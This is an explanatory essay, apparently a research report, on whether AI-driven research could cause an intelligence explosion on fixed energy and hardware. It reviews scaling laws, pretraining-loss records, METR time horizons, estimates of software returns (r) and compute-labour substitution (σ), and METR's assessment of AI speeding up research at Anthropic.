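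Ord similarly warned that it could be dangerous for AI to make research ten times as fast, even without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. He thought work on controlling AI might not speed up as much as work on its capabilities, and that society would have less chance to learn from the problems of weaker systems. Even this modest case can involve a large assumption about energy. If software efficiency alone would otherwise have doubled every year, a tenfold speed-up on a fixed power supply means getting about a thousand times as much useful work from each joule within a year.

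## How has AI capability scaled with compute so far?

A thousandfold rise in useful work per joule matters only as far as it increases capability. Researchers have measured how capability scales with compute most precisely in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

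### Scaling laws

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, based on experiments at OpenAI with models of many sizes. Loss fell smoothly as a power of training compute, and some of their trends held over more than seven factors of ten. The exponent for compute was about 0.05:

loss is proportional to 1 / compute^0.05

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (to 0.89 times its previous value), and another 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again. If hardware and software efficiency stay fixed, energy use rises in proportion to compute. The table starts with a run of 10^26 operations on the 100-megawatt example cluster.

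| Training compute | Loss relative to the start | Energy | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 1 | 28 gigawatt-hours | 12 days |
| 10^27 | 0.89 | 280 gigawatt-hours | 4 months |
| 10^28 | 0.79 | 2.8 terawatt-hours | 3 years |
| 10^29 | 0.71 | 28 terawatt-hours | 32 years |
| 10^30 | 0.63 | 280 terawatt-hours | 317 years |

The last run would use slightly more energy than all the world's AI data centers could have drawn in a year at their end-of-2025 capacity.

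A later scaling law separates the loss that better models can remove from the loss that they can't. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this equation:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and any loss above it is reducible. If developers divide their compute optimally between N and D, reducible loss scales roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it.

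For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, Hoffmann's equation gives a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total loss by just 4%, to about 1.86. Halving the reducible part would take about 90 times the compute, whereas halving the whole loss under the 2020 law would take about a million times. In Lu's illustration, halving the reducible part takes 60,000 times the compute, several hundred times more than under Hoffmann's equation. Estimates of the energy needed for scaling therefore vary enormously with the exponent and the floor.

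Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size, and outperformed it. In the effective compute equation, this was a gain in software efficiency.

### Does capability show diminishing returns?

Returns to compute clearly diminish when measured by loss. Whether they also diminish when measured by capability depends on the unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess ratings as an example. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if a program gains a steady 50 points a year, its odds grow exponentially, by about a third each year. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is more natural.

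The same choice affects returns to compute. If Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. When each doubling adds 60 points, the odds of winning grow as the square root of compute. At 120 points they grow in proportion to compute, and at 240 they grow as its square. Diminishing returns in Elo are therefore compatible with diminishing, proportional or increasing returns in odds.

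Tests with a maximum score distort progress in a different way, because scores appear to plateau as models approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, two years later, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93%. If we leave out that 6.5%, the share of questions the models got wrong fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, or by more than half.

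If one measure of capability is the logarithm of another, either both reach infinity on the same date or neither does, so Ord's test for a singularity gives the same answer for both. The choice of measure matters much more for forecasts of how fast capability will rise before any such date.

For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant measure of capability is how much a system speeds up AI research. At a given efficiency, a scaling law gives the energy needed for each reduction in loss, but it doesn't give the effect of that reduction on the speed of research, which could be small for one reduction and large for the next.

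### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures these losses on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

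Pachocki stressed nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI can therefore measure its progress in loss to two decimal places without knowing how loss translates into capability.

Loss is also a logarithm, which makes the improvement look smaller than it would on other scales. The difference between 0.99 and 0.76 is only 0.23 per token, but over a 1,000-token passage the better model gives the actual text a probability about 10^100 times as high. Neither number measures how much more mathematics the model can do.

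In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR. Two straight lines describe the trend, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and about one year at the later pace.

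Under a scaling law, the curve of loss over time flattens if effective compute grows steadily. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold every year and the exponent were 0.05, loss would fall by 11% each year, and each drop would be smaller in absolute terms because it would start from a lower loss. If the curve gets steeper, then effective compute grew faster than before, new methods or data changed the scaling law, or something is wrong with the measurements.

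We can't work out from the losses alone how much effective compute the improvement took, because Pachocki doesn't know the floor for this code. In the next table, we combine three invented floors with the exponents from the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws, neither of which comes from OpenAI's data.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76, exponent 0.05 | Same, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
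| 0 | 37-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 0.3 | about 280-fold | 6.6-fold |
| 0.6 | about 560,000-fold | 82-fold |

If efficiency had stayed fixed, the energy for a training run would have grown by the same factor. A range from three-fold to half a million-fold is too wide to help estimate returns to energy. Although the floor is unknown, the acceleration holds for any floor below the measured losses. Reducible loss has fallen even more than seven times faster in percentage terms, because the recent cuts started from a smaller amount.

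### Is the acceleration real?

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, collects several doubts about the record. One is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early slope look too flat, but it could not have produced the steep fall two years later. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that laboratories might instead report loss per byte of text, which can be compared across tokenizers.

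Ord also worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI's held-out sample is small. Pachocki also warned that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted code was a poor guide to their general abilities, given their training data. If later developers trained more heavily on code, loss on this sample could fall faster than loss on ordinary prose.

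The acceleration may also be real but temporary. On the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused computing capacity. On this account, gains that would have arrived gradually came all at once. Pachocki similarly attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

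If delayed gains explain most of the change, the average over the whole record predicts future progress better than the latest slope does. Loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or just under 0.06 a year. That rate would still be more than twice the pace before February 2026, but it would not suggest that progress is self-reinforcing.

### Large gains with almost no change in loss

Much of the progress since GPT-4 does not show up in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz pointed out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that period OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

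Kaplan, now the chief science officer of Anthropic, made a similar point in December 2026 in response to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use loss to set shared limits on AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good attempts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported the figures behind the argument. The figures pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

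| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored well below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, but not an upper bound.

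Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that the length of task a system can complete doubles with every five points on the public index. If Anthropic's version behaves the same way, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to tasks about 20 times as long, with no meaningful change in loss.

These gains still required energy. In reinforcement learning, computers generate and grade many attempts, and a reasoning model writes far more tokens per answer than an ordinary one. Loss figures don't account for the energy used in either process. So the comparison shows that capability can rise without better pretraining, but not that it can rise without additional energy.

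Anthropic has released one figure on training compute. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Training each of those models on the example cluster would have used less than 28 gigawatt-hours. Some of them advanced the frontier, so a laboratory could make progress in 2026 without a training run larger than the one in the first row of the scaling table.

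### What does longer reasoning buy?

Developers can also use more compute when they run a finished model, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. At the idealized 0.03 watt-hours per chatbot reply, reasoning for a hundred times as long would take about 3 watt-hours.

In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI published an early measurement of how capability scales with the compute used to run a model. On a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000. Returns diminished steeply whether measured in percentages or in odds of success, which rose less than fivefold, from about 3 to 1 to about 13 to 1, for a thousand times the running compute.

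Using more energy on repeated attempts helps more when a computer can reliably check the answers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one correct answer is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500, but without a checker, nobody knows which answer is correct. If the model can't solve the problem at all, extra energy doesn't help, even with a checker.

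AI research falls in between, since an experiment can test an idea but uses compute. METR (2026) proposed measuring returns in this setting with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, human contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, but called this figure very uncertain. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for experiments and running costs. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved speed by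 about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

In METR's earlier tests, agents also did better than humans on small budgets and worse on large ones. Extra running compute therefore seems to lose its value sooner than extra human labor, at least for the models METR tested. This is a problem for growth models in which a thousand times the running compute counts as a thousand times the research labor. But the contest was already highly optimized when the agents began, and newer, stronger models could have much longer horizons.

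### Did recent gains come from spending more per task?

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that developers did not achieve most of their recent progress by spending more and more on each task. If they had, the energy needed for further progress could soon become prohibitive. A reader suggested checking whether running costs have doubled faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

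Suppose task length doubles every four months. If the energy per task also doubles every four months, both rise eightfold in a year, and each hour's worth of human work still takes the same energy. If the energy per task instead doubles every three months, it rises sixteenfold in a year, and each hour's worth of work takes twice as much energy as it did a year earlier. Dollar costs are only a rough guide to energy use, because prices also reflect profit margins and the cost of chips.

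### The trend in task length

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of task length, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated estimates, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth each year. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

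Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings. METR's tasks are also tidier and easier to check than most work. In one of the shorter studies listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests.

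Ord objects to the time horizon as a scale. He compares it to an engineer's "mean time between failures", which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on METR's kinds of task at any length, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less compute.

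A simple model shows how much the measure of capability matters. If an AI system is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, one with a time horizon of one hour completes an hour-long task 50% of the time. Horizons of two, four and eight hours raise that to 71%, 84% and 92%, so each doubling adds less to the success rate than the one before. A user with an hour-long task would notice diminishing returns, but as the horizon kept doubling, a user with a week-long task would go from almost certain failure to a real chance of success.

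Naam argues that the trend also overstates what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI, he calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference is expected because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast.

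A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam's more serious criticism is that the gap is widening, because task lengths inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts implied. If so, the growth rate on real work is lower too. However, researchers may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, but it is hard to know whether any such adjustment is large enough.

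### Which growth curves fit the data?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola with a singularity. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of the data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this as it added later models. The four measures of capability were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes built from tests of mathematics and machine-learning problems.

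Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, the machine-learning problems, a single straight line fit best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

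If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line, the horizon itself grows exponentially. If Epoch AI had instead found that the logarithm rises exponentially, the horizon would be growing double-exponentially. Several faster curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact form of growth. Hyperbolic growth remains possible, but the data don't require it.

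Trends at individual companies support the idea that the growth rate occasionally jumps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, pointed out that this change was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's pace doubled separately in late 2025. Each company's progress looked roughly linear before and after its jump. In a study of research speed at Anthropic, METR attributes most of the company's acceleration to help from AI, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic may just have benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning. A new training method could raise the growth rate once, whereas a self-sustaining loop should keep raising it.

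The evidence supports a power law with a small exponent between loss and training compute, over at least seven orders of magnitude of compute. For capability over time, it supports linear growth on the index and exponential growth in task length, with a change of pace when reasoning models arrived. The index trend covers only about four years, and the task-length trend covers only tasks that take from a few seconds to about a day. Extending either trend by another factor of a thousand is a guess, because nobody has observed those conditions.

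None of the trends over time isolates the effect of energy. Between 2022 and 2026, developers simultaneously used more power, bought more efficient chips, improved their software and spent more on reinforcement learning. The gains could have come mostly from extra energy or mostly from better efficiency, and the curve would look the same.

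## Can software research keep raising capability on fixed hardware?

Holding hardware fixed separates the effect of better software from that of extra energy. Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends mainly on two quantities. The first is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The second is σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, which measures how well additional thinking by researchers can replace additional experiments.

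### How fast has software improved?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They first collected measurements of software efficiency's doubling time, which is how long the compute needed for a given level of performance takes to halve.

OpenAI found that the compute needed to train image recognition models fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months in machine translation and every four months in the board game Go. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months. An informal analysis of the price of running language models gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Eth and Davidson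 used a doubling time of six months as a compromise.

At that rate, efficiency quadruples every year. A year later, a result that took twelve days of training on the 100-megawatt example cluster would take three days and use a quarter of the energy.

Fast progress doesn't imply a high r, because the number of researchers has also grown fast. If efficiency doubles every six months while cumulative research effort doubles every year, r is 2. If research effort also doubles every six months, r is only 1, and the self-improvement loop would not accelerate.

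For computer vision, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning from less data in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic problems. Eth and Davidson made a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, but warned readers not to rely on it. They based it on the median algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year.

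A headcount is a crude measure of research effort. If newcomers contributed less than earlier researchers, effort grew more slowly than the headcount and the true r is higher. But researchers also had far more compute each year, which a headcount doesn't include. If the extra compute produced much of the progress, the true r for people or AI systems working on fixed hardware is lower.

Eth and Davidson thought that r might currently be between 1 and 4 after including new abilities and improvements made after pretraining, which the efficiency figures don't fully capture. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

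### From an r of 1.4 to an r of 1.2

Forethought's follow-up paper, the source of the software ceilings used earlier, makes these adjustments one at a time. It counts software as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers improve by an equally useful amount.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
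| Improvements after pretraining add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer move to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI fully automates research | 1.2 |

The fifth step accounts for the loss of easy discoveries when hardware stops growing. Each increase in hardware let researchers look for methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had searched before. To estimate how much progress came from this, Forethought compared Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's 16-month doubling time, which was measured at a fixed level of performance, and multiplied r by 9/16.

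The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. The median of 1.2 is sensitive to two of the steps. The second step relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and without it the final figure would be 0.6. The fifth step removes 44% of the measured rate of progress, the share it attributes to larger hardware. If that share were a little over half, the median would fall below 1.

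Forethought then modeled how fast an intelligence explosion could go. It assumed that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900 while compute for experiments stays fixed. It guessed that software progress would immediately become two to 32 times faster, with a median of eight.

Much of the early speed comes from this initial jump. Forethought starts from a doubling time of three months, shorter than the six months above because it includes gains in ability. An eightfold speed-up reduces that to about 11 days. With the median values, each later doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so even without a ceiling the tenth would take about eight days. In Forethought's model, r falls from 1.2 to zero at the ceiling, so it drops below 1 only a sixth of the way there, counted in doublings.

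Forethought puts the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. Three years of recent progress corresponds to roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute. On fixed hardware, that would require getting roughly a thousand times as much useful work out of each joule.

The largest software gain that Forethought could cite for training a particular language model to the same standard was about 100-fold in three years, for GPT-2. Forethought bases its case for much larger gains on a comparison with people. A person's lifetime of learning may take about 10^24 operations, whereas Forethought assumes that the first AI system able to automate AI research will need 10^28. The example cluster would take three years to perform 10^28 operations but less than three hours to perform 10^24. The comparison suggests room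 for a 10,000-fold improvement, but it doesn't show that researchers can find it, and the estimate of the brain's computation is very rough.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most existing estimates of software progress are misleading. The estimates it collects range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

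If that guess is right, many calculations of r use too low a rate, often an earlier figure of threefold a year, or about 1.6 doublings. Tenfold a year is about 3.3 doublings, so the same growth in research effort would imply an r about twice as high.

But much of the progress may have come from training larger models with methods researchers had already invented. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study the post discusses, compared the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with a modern version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

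Most of that gain came from the move to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind demonstrated with Chinchilla. After these discoveries, measured efficiency could keep rising simply because developers trained larger models. A calculation that attributes the whole gain to research effort therefore overstates r. It also overstates how far capability per joule can rise on a fixed energy supply, because part of the measured gain appeared only when developers used more energy.

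The size of this effect is uncertain. The study's largest experiments used 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure assumes the trend continues to 100,000 times as much compute. Better training data also explains some of the progress, and might continue to help on fixed hardware. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

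Even gains from data can involve uncounted energy use. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation works well for reproducing an existing ability with less compute, but it is less useful for creating an ability that no model yet has, which an intelligence explosion requires.

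The post concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had previously thought, though still possible. It gives roughly a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year once AI automates the research.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The growth equation used earlier assumed that all the power goes to running AI researchers. Real laboratories also need compute to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include both:

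dS/dt = θ × S^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is compute for experiments and L is research labor, both human and artificial. θ is a constant, λ is the crowding penalty as before, and φ equals 1 − β in the earlier notation, so it is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. F combines compute and labor into a single quantity, effective research effort:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labor. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If chips and power are fixed, K stays constant while better software increases L, and there are three cases.

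- **σ above 1.** Labor can replace compute well enough for research effort to grow in proportion to labor in the long run. An explosion occurs if λ is greater than β, which is the earlier condition that r is above 1.
- **σ equal to 1.** Labor still helps without limit, but less. An explosion now requires (1−γ) × λ to be greater than β.
- **σ below 1.** Research effort has an upper limit, however much labor is available. An explosion requires φ to be above 1, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

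Whitfill and Wu think an explosion is implausible in the last case, because if φ were above 1, even a constant number of human researchers could produce one.

The table shows how much research effort rises when labor increases and compute stays fixed. Labor and compute have equal weight, and both start at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
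| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | about 320,000 | none |

At a σ of 0.8, a million times as much labor produces only 14 times as much research effort. The upper limit on research effort is proportional to K, the compute for experiments. So if σ is below 1, a sustained explosion needs either more efficient chips or more power, and the software half of reading (b) is not enough.

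A σ of 1 can also change the result. In the earlier example, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4, so r was 1.5 and progress accelerated. If experiment compute and AI labor have equal weight, effective returns to AI labor fall to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and progress slows down. Forethought's model also uses a σ of 1 and equal weights. Its final estimates of r already include this reduction, and their median is above 1 only because the model assumes a lower β of 0.25, which means the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly.

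### Two opposite estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 observations, each covering one AI company in one year. The companies were DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies switch strongly to compute when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, σ is high.

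The first calculation gave a σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher if the price of compute halved relative to wages. On this estimate, researchers' work and compute are good substitutes.

The second calculation used the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models instead of raw compute. It gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and when σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

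The same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, it has moved strongly towards the input that became cheaper. Now suppose that its largest models also take six times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs three times as much relative to wages, but the laboratory runs the same number per researcher. It hasn't replaced any of these more expensive experiments with labor, so σ is zero when measured in full-size experiments.

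The choice between the calculations depends on whether experiments must grow along with the models. If raw compute, which the first calculation uses, were the right measure, including the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but it did. The second calculation relies on poorer data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

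These data don't support much confidence in either estimate. Together, the estimates show that the case for an explosion on fixed hardware can depend on a fact about how labs work that outsiders have barely measured.

### How tightly would compute bind?

Davidson and Eth argue that automated researchers would find ways around a shortage of experiments. The AI systems could design tests more carefully, catch bugs before running anything, stop unpromising runs early and work on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and scaffolds. They could also learn more from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

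A fixed cluster could run many more experiments if each one were small. If the example cluster did nothing else, it could run about 31 experiments a year at 10^26 operations each. If each experiment were a thousandth of that size, it could run about 31,000, each taking 17 minutes. But small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work at small scale but not at large scale. It adds that trying to train a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

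Eth and Davidson also argue that software progress reduces the compute that experiments need. If better methods let a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level. This holds for experiments that aim for a fixed level of performance. But if researchers must always test ideas at the size of the newest model, better software improves the experiment and the model equally, so the number of full-size experiments that fixed hardware can run stays the same.

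AI researchers' estimates suggest that a shortage of compute would slow progress without stopping it. For the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasters asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the typical answer was 40%. If research speed follows a power law, that implies an exponent of about 0.22 for compute, a fairly weak dependence. But the question concerned a tenfold shortage, while an explosion would increase the ratio of labor to compute thousands of times. If σ is below 1, compute matters more as that ratio rises.

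Progress can still speed up temporarily when σ is below 1. In the row for σ = 0.8, research effort can rise up to 16-fold. With a crowding penalty of 0.6, progress could become about five times as fast before ideas got harder to find and slowed it again. That would be too little for a singularity, but it might be enough to fit several years of progress into one year.

Training time is another possible limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists training compute among the bottlenecks, along with human labor, compute for experiments and data. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could cut runs to a third of their length and use the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. Forethought's main conclusions hardly changed when it added retraining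 to its simulation, because the simulated progress over the first year doesn't require training times to approach zero.

### What did METR find at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence on AI's contribution to AI research. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

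By one estimate, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its former pace, in one year. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or three. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

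METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But Anthropic's compute still grew, so this was not progress on fixed hardware. If growing compute contributed half of the earlier progress, as Forethought assumes for AI in general, and kept contributing the same amount, software progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

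AI systems mostly assisted people with the research, even though METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the systems could not yet make the most important contributions to training on their own.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for a share below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also had a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

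software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This is the case in which σ equals 1. If labor and research compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast, but doubling labor alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. METR (2026) had guessed in a July note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double, and Greenblatt's formula gives almost exactly that figure.

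### Do the Anthropic figures reveal σ or r?

The calculation still needs a figure for the increase in labor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. With research compute held constant, a 12-fold increase in labor would make software progress about 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, compared with the 2.8 times implied by the index and Forethought's assumption. Lowering σ to about 0.7, with the same weights, would remove the difference.

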